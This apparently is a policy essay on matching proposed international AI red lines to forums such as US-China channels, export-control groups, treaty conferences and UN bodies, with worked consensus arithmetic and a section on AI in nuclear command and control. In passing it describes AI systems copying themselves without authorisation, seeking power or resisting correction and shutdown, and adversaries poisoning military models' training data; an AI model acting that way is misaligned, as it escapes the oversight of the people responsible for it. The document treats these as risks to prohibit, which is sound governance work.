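# Choosing the international forum for each AI red line

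## What AI red lines are and who can adopt them

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specified use, capability or behaviour of artificial intelligence, such as a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Most AI regulation instead lets a developer or user go ahead if they assess and reduce the risk, for example by requiring a company to test its model and fix what it finds. The idea of red lines comes from arms control and the laws of war. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which all rest on the judgement that careful management is not enough for some risks.

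Nobody has authority over AI worldwide, so a red line becomes an international rule only if states or companies adopt it in a forum. A forum is any body, meeting series or diplomatic channel in which they can make a commitment. Forums differ a great deal in who takes part and whether the commitments are binding, and a red line that passes easily in one may have no chance of passing in another.

### Uses and capabilities

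A use-based red line forbids using AI in a particular way. One example is the ban on giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government would violate the ban by granting that authority, but the system's ability to launch missiles would not itself be a violation.

A capability-based red line forbids building or releasing a system that can do a certain thing. The standard example is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human authorisation. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Chinese and Western scientists who meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), lists this first among five red lines. It would rule out any system that can copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part. The developer crosses such a line by building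 or releasing the system, whatever anyone later does with it.

Many documents use "behaviour" where others use "capability". The two overlap, but a model that knows how to make a pathogen and reliably refuses to explain it has the capability without the behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a behavioural red line that would require systems to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, even from users who try to trick them. On whether developers of today's language models could prove that their systems comply, the article concludes that "probably they cannot."

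Either kind of line can often cover the same harm. A state can forbid its police to use AI for mass surveillance, or it can require developers to build systems that will not carry it out. In practice, the two kinds differ in when regulators can act. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out, regulators can test for a capability before a model's release, whereas they can punish a forbidden use only after someone has committed it. The same dispute arises in domestic policy, where, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of regulating uses want to leave developers free to experiment, and advocates of regulating models want to put the burden on developers so that everyone else can use AI as they see fit.

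Capability-based lines apply earlier but are harder to define. Self-replication is one of the easier cases because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power seeking", another of the five lines in the scientists' statement, is much harder. It is unclear, for example, whether a persuasive answer counts, or a request for more computing power to finish a legitimate job. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines on automated AI research would work at all. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. No drafting seems able to remove this trade-off.

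### The Global Call and its deadline

The best-known attempt to get red lines adopted is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter launched on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Schwab and colleagues name a third co-lead, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. More than 300 prominent people have signed the letter, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and a few senior staff of AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist.

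The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines in operation and strongly enforced. The letter does not specify the lines. Its organisers say that scientists and diplomats will have to decide on them, but the organisers give ten examples, including six uses of AI and four AI behaviours.

After six workshops in five countries, the organisers reported that the same six areas had come up every time:

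- uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where uplift means the ability that AI adds to what someone could already do without it
- loss of control, meaning AI systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They describe this as independent convergence, but they convened the workshops themselves, which weakens the claim somewhat. The list also varies a little between sources. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records one of those workshops, a closed session of 76 experts in London in December 2025, and lists seven areas. It combines manipulation and children's safety into one area, and adds AI control of critical infrastructure as well as human rights and justice. Still, the lists largely overlap, and the overlap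 is a reasonable guide to what people who favour red lines want to prohibit.

As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something weaker, urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and for a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But Donald Trump told the General Assembly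 that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

The nearest thing to a new red line between major powers came from a bilateral meeting, without a UN vote. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It covers only two states and one use and has no visible enforcement, so it falls far short of what the campaign asked for.

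### The forums available

Five kinds of forum come up in proposals for AI red lines. Bilateral channels and talks among the P5 are the smallest. The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Export-control groups are informal groups of supplier states, such as the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials, whose members agree on lists of goods and technology that exporters may not ship without a licence. Treaty conferences are regular meetings of the parties to an existing convention. The other two kinds are UN bodies and the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The table lists the UN's two main organs separately because they have so little in common.

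| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Strongest instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral and P5 channels | Two governments, or the five permanent members | Every participant must agree | A treaty among the participants |
| Export-control groups | A few dozen supplier states, which admit new members themselves | Consensus | A common control list, without force in international law, which each member enforces through national licensing |
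| Treaty conferences | The parties to an existing convention | Usually consensus; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | A protocol or amendment, binding on the parties that accept it |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions; no veto | A resolution, or a treaty text for states to ratify |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, including the P5 | Nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member | A decision binding on all UN members |
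| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Each participant chooses whether to sign | A political commitment |

The decision rule matters as much as the membership. Under a consensus rule, a single objecting member can block adoption. In November 2026, for example, many parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, wanted to open negotiations on legal rules for autonomous weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled. In effect, the parties agreed to more talks (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). But the rule has a benefit too,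 because a text adopted by consensus has no declared opponent among the states that must carry it out.

### What each instrument can do

A political commitment is a public undertaking that isn't binding under international law, so nobody can take a signatory to court for breaking it. However, it needs no ratification, so states can adopt it quickly, and companies can sign it too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union signed a statement on severe AI risks, and 16 AI developers signed a parallel set of safety commitments. The number of developers had grown to 20 by the time of the OECD-hosted article. The developers promised to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a risk as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". With that qualifier, the promise is a commitment to manage risk rather than a prohibition, and citing Seoul as a red line without mentioning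 it would overstate what the developers agreed to.

A General Assembly resolution is a formal recommendation that shows how many states support a position but does not oblige any of them to act on it. Recommendations by other universal bodies, meaning forums open to all states, have the same limit. In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that includes a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* accurately describes this ban as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states", but it is not binding. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty text by vote after a smaller body has deadlocked. It did this in 1996 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which India had blocked in the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions require consensus. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several of the states whose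 ratification it requires have not ratified it.

A Security Council decision binds every UN member at once, without ratification. The UN has no stronger tool, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its use. In practice, the Council can impose a red line on every state except those five, two of which are home to nearly all frontier AI. Segerie, who directs CeSIA, reported that almost every country speaking in a 2025 Council debate favoured some red lines, including China and France. These speeches are useful evidence of governments' attitudes, but they create no obligations, and a government can support "human control" in general while opposing any particular text.

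A treaty creates legal obligations only for the states that ratify it. The campaign's organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as proof that middle powers and civil society can write binding law when the largest military powers refuse to join. The treaties do show this, but they placed no obligation on the powers that refused. Whether a rule is legally binding also does not determine whether it has practical effect. Customs officers act on export-control lists daily, although the lists bind nobody in international law. A treaty among states that host no frontier developer would be binding on those states but would not stop any developer from training a frontier model.

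### One home for each line, or one agreement

These differences are the basis for the claim that different red lines belong in different forums. A prohibition holds only if the parties able to break it have accepted it and someone competent can detect a breach. Who those parties are and who can detect a breach vary by red line. Only nuclear-armed states can hand launch authority to a machine, so they can settle the matter among themselves. The United States and China reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats it as something to build on. Many groups might want AI's help with chemical or biological weapons, but international conventions already ban the weapons, and licensing officers and inspectors already know the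 materials. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has begun listing ways that AI could assist misuse in its field. An AI system that replicates itself or escapes control could start in one country and harm all the others, so a red line against it seems to need a body that includes every country.

Separate adoption also has a tactical advantage, because a deadlock over autonomous weapons need not delay a rule on nuclear launch. In a package deal, states accept or reject all parts together, so every part has to wait for agreement on the most contested one.

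Much of the case for matching each red line to its own forum is still conjecture, and the campaign's leaders have not settled the question. CeSIA's *AI red lines a research agenda* leaves open which route to prioritise "for a given red line" and lists a Security Council resolution, a General Assembly resolution, a G7 agreement and a bilateral deal or coalition formed at a summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) divides the work among four institutions, but by function rather than by prohibition. Whether a forum suits a particular red line depends on criteria such as whether it includes the states able to cross that line.

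The rival view is that red lines need one comprehensive agreement. A single general-purpose model might help develop a pathogen, attack a power grid and copy itself, so three forums would be writing rules for the same model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one treaty with a compute threshold, a set amount of computation above which development would require strict oversight, and auditors with authority to pause the work. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, on the ground that no one, anywhere, can be allowed to develop it even once. If that is right, any gap between forums is unacceptable. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also favours joint mechanisms, including emergency powers to suspend hazardous research across borders.

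### What states already prohibit at home

Negotiators usually find it easier to agree internationally on rules that their own laws already contain. To see how many such rules exist, Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, which have influence in AI governance but host no frontier developer, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the European Union. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a specified harm regardless of the design or intent behind it.

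The use-based prohibitions are also more often binding. About half of them are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56 per cent do not address how to detect a breach. Coverage is thinnest where the potential harm is greatest. The researchers found only one prohibition on CBRN uplift and none on offensive cyber capability. The provisions on loss of control take four forms, which a negotiator could not merge into one clause without rewriting them all. Emirati ethics guidance forbids AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously, New South Wales asks its agencies about self-replication limits and kill switches, India recommends human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

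Schwab and colleagues contrast this record with an international debate that, in their reading, is largely about capabilities. The contrast holds for the scientists' statement of 2024, whose five lines all concern what AI systems can do or might do by themselves. It is weaker for the Global Call, most of whose examples are uses, and it nearly disappears in what governments have negotiated, since nuclear launch, autonomous weapons and human involvement in military operations are uses too. The study could not have covered those because it excluded defence and national security, along with all American and Chinese law. Its finding of a strong tilt towards uses therefore applies to civilian rules in countries that buy frontier AI.

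Some of that tilt exists because middle powers can extend their criminal codes and online-safety laws to a new misuse, but cannot license a model built abroad by a company outside their reach. A broad forum can therefore start on use-based lines by collecting rules that many members already have. It would have almost nothing to start from on capability-based lines, and most members could not inspect a model before release. Experts at the London session drew the same conclusion about loss of control, calling US-China coordination a prerequisite for any universal line.

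## How to test whether a forum fits a red line

Seven questions decide whether a forum suits a red line. Their order matters, because a "no" early on can make the later answers irrelevant.

1. Whose conduct has to change?
2. Are those actors, or the governments that can control them, members of the forum?
3. Does the forum's mandate cover the subject?
4. Who can block a decision?
5. Can the forum produce an instrument strong enough to change the conduct?
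6. Can anyone detect a breach?
7. Can the forum act before the capability spreads?

The list applies only to red lines that need an international forum, and some don't. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* gives four reasons for states to take a subject beyond national law: harm crosses borders, companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and national systems have to work together. At least the first three apply to a ban on releasing models that help people make pathogens, but arguably none apply to a ban on social scoring by a state's own agencies.

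### Whose conduct has to change

The answer depends on how each actor's restraint adds up to safety for everyone. Economists would call that safety a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. They had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member of a community contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other cases of practical importance. If x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions and X is the amount everyone ends up with, the rules are:

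| Rule | Amount supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Discovering a vaccine |

The examples come from the economist Scott Barrett. In his chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006), he works out what each rule means for international institutions.

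A ban on releasing dangerous models follows the weakest-link rule. If nineteen developers keep such a model private and the twentieth publishes its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, the public is about as exposed as if all twenty had published. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. He expects countries to spend too little on preventing an attack, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot rely on the others. He expects them to spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

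A weakest-link red line needs a universal forum only if every state is able to break it. Smallpox could survive in any country, so the eradication campaign needed them all. Very few countries host a developer that can train a frontier model, so for now a small forum could include all the governments it needs. As more countries gain the capability, a forum with the same members will no longer include every state that could break the red line.

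The incentives are better than they look, because nobody can rely on others' efforts when the smallest contribution sets the total. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply these weakest-link goods less than the standard theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed the pattern in experiments, where free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot.

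Much depends, though, on whether the last holdout would want to comply once everyone else had. Barrett draws this distinction for disease eradication. If the last infected country would choose to eliminate the disease once all the others had done so, countries only need to coordinate. If it would still rather not, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the others do, and the agreement needs enforcement. The same distinction can be applied to any red line. A government has little to gain from the public release of a model that helps people make pathogens, because its own population is exposed too, but a company might gain users and market share. Governments may therefore need only assurance that the others will comply, while their companies need to be bound by law.

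Some actors will fall short even when they want to comply. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million extra and brought benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year, yet the campaign nearly failed, partly because some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows formally that lowering even one participant's costs benefits everyone. A forum for a weakest-link red line should therefore be able to pay for testing and enforcement in the countries least able to afford them.

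Total-effort red lines depend less on every country taking part. If twenty countries suppress AI-generated child abuse material and the rest do nothing, there is less of it than before. A coalition can start with willing countries and recruit others later, provided it includes the largest contributors to the problem. The danger is that the harmful activity moves to countries outside the coalition. Barrett describes how cutting pollution raises a country's industrial costs and shifts production to countries that have not cut theirs, and operators of manipulation services could move in the same way. He also doubts that the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that took effect without the United States, would reduce global emissions at all.

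A best-shot good needs only one capable supplier. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for American patients, and the whole world uses them. Prohibitions seldom work this way, because one country's restraint does not restrain others. The exception is when a few states control a scarce input that every violator needs. Those states can withhold it from anyone who rejects the rule, so the forum needs to include only them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* applies this reasoning to advanced chips and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement backed by chip tracking. Export-control groups rest on the same logic.

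Scarce-input control has two weak points. The weakest-link rule still applies among the suppliers, because one who keeps selling is enough to defeat the control. The input also has to be scarce when the violation happens. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, but running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer, so chip controls can support a limit on training much better than a ban on transferring existing models.

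Where there is a choice, Barrett's analysis favours the smaller forum because agreements there are easier to enforce. Two states can agree that each will comply only as long as the other does. If one cheats, the other is better off retaliating, so the threat is credible. In a large forum, a state that stops complying to punish a cheat mostly hurts itself and the other compliers. When the United States stayed out of Kyoto, the others carried on without it. On this reasoning, the best forum is the smallest one that contains everyone able to break the rule.

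Small and large forums can also work together. Verdier argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the superpowers' bilateral deals, which mixed threats and bribes, were an efficient part of the multilateral effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Mandate, strength, detection and speed

Companies are not members of most forums, so the question is usually whether the governments with jurisdiction over them are members. Near-complete membership may have to be enough. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) plans for an agreement signed by the NATO states and China, which would leave some capability outside. To address this gap, he proposes a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, so that members can respond if an outsider catches up.

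When a forum lacks a mandate, opponents can easily resist a text without discussing its substance. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, considered a Russian draft on AI governance. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft also leaves out military applications, so it could not be used for a red line on weapons even if everyone supported it.

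How strong an instrument must be depends on how much an actor would gain by breaking the rule. Pilots and air traffic controllers follow international language rules with little enforcement because nobody gains from being misunderstood. Countries were tempted to cheat on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Barrett, it worked because it restricted trade with non-members and covered developing countries' costs. A political commitment may therefore be enough for a red line that actors have little reason to cross, but if crossing it is tempting, even a ratified treaty may be too weak without penalties.

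A forum's default rule for who is bound also matters. States normally have to opt into a treaty, which works badly for a weakest-link problem. The World Health Organization's constitution instead makes the organization's regulations binding on every member that does not expressly reject them. Few of the forums in AI proposals have a similar rule.

How easily a violation can be detected depends partly on how the red line is worded, since a model's release is public but a training run can be secret. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has called for an international reporting regime covering developers and companies that supply computing power. He expects it to reveal attempts to avoid domestic regulation, according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). Past agreements can help show whether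 a forum can use such information. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines how members of each international security agreement it covers shared decision-making power and whether anyone was suspected of non-compliance. A forum that has already handled an accusation has some advantage over one without that experience.

Time is short. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that an international body would struggle to write standards that keep up with the technology. In a slow forum, the actors able to cross the line may also be different after three years of negotiation, and the negotiators would then have to reconsider whose conduct must change.

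### The arithmetic of consensus and voting

Suppose a forum has ten doubtful members, and each will independently consent to a text with probability 0.9. Under a consensus rule all ten must consent, which has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, seven are enough. Adding the chances of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten consents gives 0.057 + 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.987, or about 99 per cent.

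If the forum also has thirty certain supporters, the two-thirds vote is already won, but the chance of consensus stays at 35 per cent. Cutting the number of doubtful states helps much more. The chance rises to 59 per cent with five of them and 81 per cent with two. For ten states to have a 90 per cent chance of consensus, each would have to be about 99 per cent likely to agree.

Barrett observes, however, that joining a treaty is "rarely an independent decision". After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Australia stayed out too, and Canada ratified only after some hesitation. Allies follow each other, and a crisis between major powers can harden many states' positions at once.

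In a simple model of the effect, relations between the major powers are good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. Each state consents with probability 0.98 when relations are good and 0.58 when they are bad. Each state's average probability of consent is still 0.9, but the results change a good deal.

| Ten doubtful states | Consensus succeeds | Two-thirds vote succeeds |
|---|---|---|
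| Independent, 0.9 each | 35% | 99% |
| Shared political climate, 0.9 on average | 65% | 87% |
| All ten always decide alike | 90% | 90% |
| One firm opponent, the other nine independent at 0.9 | 0% | 95% |

When states' decisions are linked, consensus is more likely and a successful vote is less certain, so the 35 per cent figure probably exaggerates the disadvantage of consensus among friendly states. Among hostile states the figure is too high, because one determined opponent reduces the chance of consensus to zero. The two rules have produced very different results on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The following month, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) described Russia holding up the consensus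 talks in Geneva, and an Associated Press report in Arab News attributed the weaker final agreement to Russia's opposition.

Winning a vote does not mean that states will change their conduct. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. They are six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, so most of the states that could break the rule voted against it.

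The Second Committee passed the Russian AI draft by a closer vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes and 42 according to Kommersant. The votes in favour made up 58 per cent of those cast, enough for a simple majority but short of two-thirds. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan all opposed the draft, which still has to go before the full Assembly in December.

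*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) offers a reason why so many organisations accept consensus. No outside authority can force a sovereign state to obey a decision, so a voting rule works only if the outvoted members still find it worthwhile to comply. In the paper's model, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. A red line that fails unless both the United States and China observe it needs the consent of both, whatever the voting rule. If each is independently 90 per cent likely to agree, the red line's chance of success is at most 81 per cent.

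### A worked example: releasing a model with serious biological uplift

One example is a ban on releasing any model that gives serious biological uplift, meaning it lets people without specialist training do work towards a biological weapon that they couldn't do before. The ban has to change the conduct of developers able to build such a model, nearly all of whom are in the United States and China, and the problem follows the weakest-link rule. Three forums are plausible: a US-China channel, the Australia Group, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans the weapons themselves. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). A different assessor could move most of them by a point.

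| Criterion | US-China channel | Australia Group | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mandate | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Freedom from blocking | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Strength of instrument | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Detection | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **15** | **11** |

The US-China channel covers most of the capable developers, and the two leaders can settle an issue in one meeting. But the talks have centred on military AI, so biology would be a new subject, and the terms of the Shenzhen understanding have not been published. The Australia Group already deals with biological materials and technology, its members mostly trust each other, and several of them run institutes that can test models, but China is not a member. Nearly every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which can in principle adopt binding law. However, it works by consensus, normally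 holds its review conferences five years apart, and has no inspectorate that could carry out tests.

Each forum comes first under a weighting that a reasonable person could defend. With equal weights, the Australia Group wins comfortably. If membership counts three times as much as each other criterion, because one missing developer can defeat the ban, the order reverses, with the BWC on 19, the US-China channel on 18 and the Australia Group on 17. If speed also counts triple, the US-China channel leads with 24, ahead of the Australia Group on 21 and the BWC on 19.

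Membership also works better as a minimum requirement than as one score in a total. The Australia Group tops the first ranking because of its high marks for detection and mandate, but skill in testing can't make up for the absence of one of the two countries that matter most. If a forum must score at least 3 on membership, the Australia Group is ruled out as the sole home for this red line. If a zero on detection or speed also disqualifies a forum, the BWC is ruled out too. The US-China channel passes both tests but has the lowest marks for mandate and instrument, which suggests that it could reach a first agreement and would then need another forum to turn that into detailed rules and extend it to other countries.

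### The objection that scoring hides politics

Critics of such tables object that the numbers make a political choice look technical, and they are largely right. Finke faces the same problem when grading conditions for relaxing a treaty limit on AI training. He ranks accuracy (whether a condition tracks the real risk) first, followed by preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but this ranking depends on his assumption about what the signatories believe. The more seriously governments take large-scale AI risk, the less the last three criteria should matter to them. Two governments that weigh the criteria differently could therefore agree on every score in a table and still choose different forums.

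The choice of criteria is political too. None of the seven questions asks whether states outside a forum had any say in its rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* treats technological blockades as a strain on global cooperation and wants the UN's scientific panel on AI to take a guiding role. A government that shares this view will see a club of suppliers' easy agreement as a sign that other states were left out. In the Second Committee, Cuba said that developing countries need a meaningful role in setting the rules, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the UN's next dialogue on AI. Exclusion also creates a practical problem, because a country shut out today may host a capable developer in a few years and will have little reason to respect a weakest-link rule it had no part in writing.

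Governments also cannot average their preferences. Barrett cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method can reliably combine individual rankings into a consistent collective one.

Still, a diplomat who picks a forum by instinct is also weighting criteria, and nobody else can see the weights. Writing them down lets others change them and check whether the same forum ranks first. In the biological example the top forum changes, so the table isn't enough to decide on a forum. But however much weight negotiators give to speed or inclusion, they would have to solve or work around China's absence from the Australia Group and the BWC's inability to test a model.

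## Nuclear command and control in great-power channels

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only those nine could let a machine decide to use them. No other AI red line involves so few actors, and none of these is a company. Most proposals therefore leave the subject to the great powers, either in talks between the United States and China or among the P5. That choice is partly right, because four of the P5 have promised in joint statements that humans will make the final decision. But Russia has not joined them, four other nuclear-armed states are outside the P5, and the best-known promise covers only one step in the launch process.

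### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, computers, communication links and people through which a government manages its nuclear forces. Specialists often name the communications separately and call the system NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The system's everyday work includes planning and looking after the forces, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary by two researchers at a Singapore school of international studies. When an attack seems to be under way, the work has four stages.

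| Stage | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, radars track objects in flight, and analysts judge whether an attack has begun | Sorting sensor data, flagging launches, estimating targets |
| Decision | Advisers brief the leader who can order a strike, and the leader picks a prepared option or waits | Summarising intelligence, predicting the enemy's next move, ranking the options |
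| Transmission | Staff encode the order and send it to crews, who check that it is authentic | Routing messages around damaged links, spotting forged orders |
| Launch | Crews on land, at sea or in the air carry out the order | Updating flight plans or, at the extreme, firing without a crew |

Automation at these stages is much older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had been lost, a small crew in a bunker could order the missiles to launch. Programmers wrote the rules for such systems in advance. RSIS uses the term AI only for systems that learn from large datasets, whose mistakes are harder to predict.

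The command in charge of American nuclear forces already uses such systems. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The commander was talking about interpreting large streams of data, which belongs to the first two stages, and did not suggest that AI could launch anything. Kimball worries that faster processing will speed up the whole operation until people can no longer properly oversee the decisions or the plans behind them.

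### What human control over the decision leaves out

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The promise rules out letting a machine make that decision. A government could still let AI detect an attack, estimate its size, rank the responses and draft the order, provided that a person gave final approval.

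A Cold War false alarm shows why that gap matters. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov worked at the warning stage and had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace him with a model that classifies sensor data and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made.

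Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on a judgement like his. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A warning system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

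About 99 alarms in 100 are therefore false, although the system is right on 99.99 per cent of days. In a crisis that raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000, about 91 per cent of alarms would be real. Sensor data alone cannot show whether the country is in such a crisis. Somebody has to judge the political situation, as Petrov did when he asked whether anyone would start a war with five missiles.

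The traditional American safeguard is to check an alarm against two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar. If both have the error rates above and fail independently, an alarm from both on an ordinary day is right about 99 per cent of the time. But if a single AI model processes both feeds, and one in ten of its false alarms appears in both, the figure drops to about 9 per cent. The officer on duty would still see two confirmations and might not know that both came from the same model.

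RSIS adds reasons to expect such errors. Militaries have little data for training these models or measuring their accuracy, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in real operations. An adversary could corrupt the training data to make a model ignore certain threats, and perhaps nobody would notice before a crisis. Operators under pressure may defer to a model's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. In each case a human would still make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 wording requires, but on the basis of bad information.

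### Four of the five on record

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a broader promise in 2022. In a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording covers warning and advice ("informing") as well as transmission and launch ("executing"). It still leaves governments plenty of room for interpretation, because each decides which actions are "critical", and an officer who reads an AI-written summary is arguably "involved".

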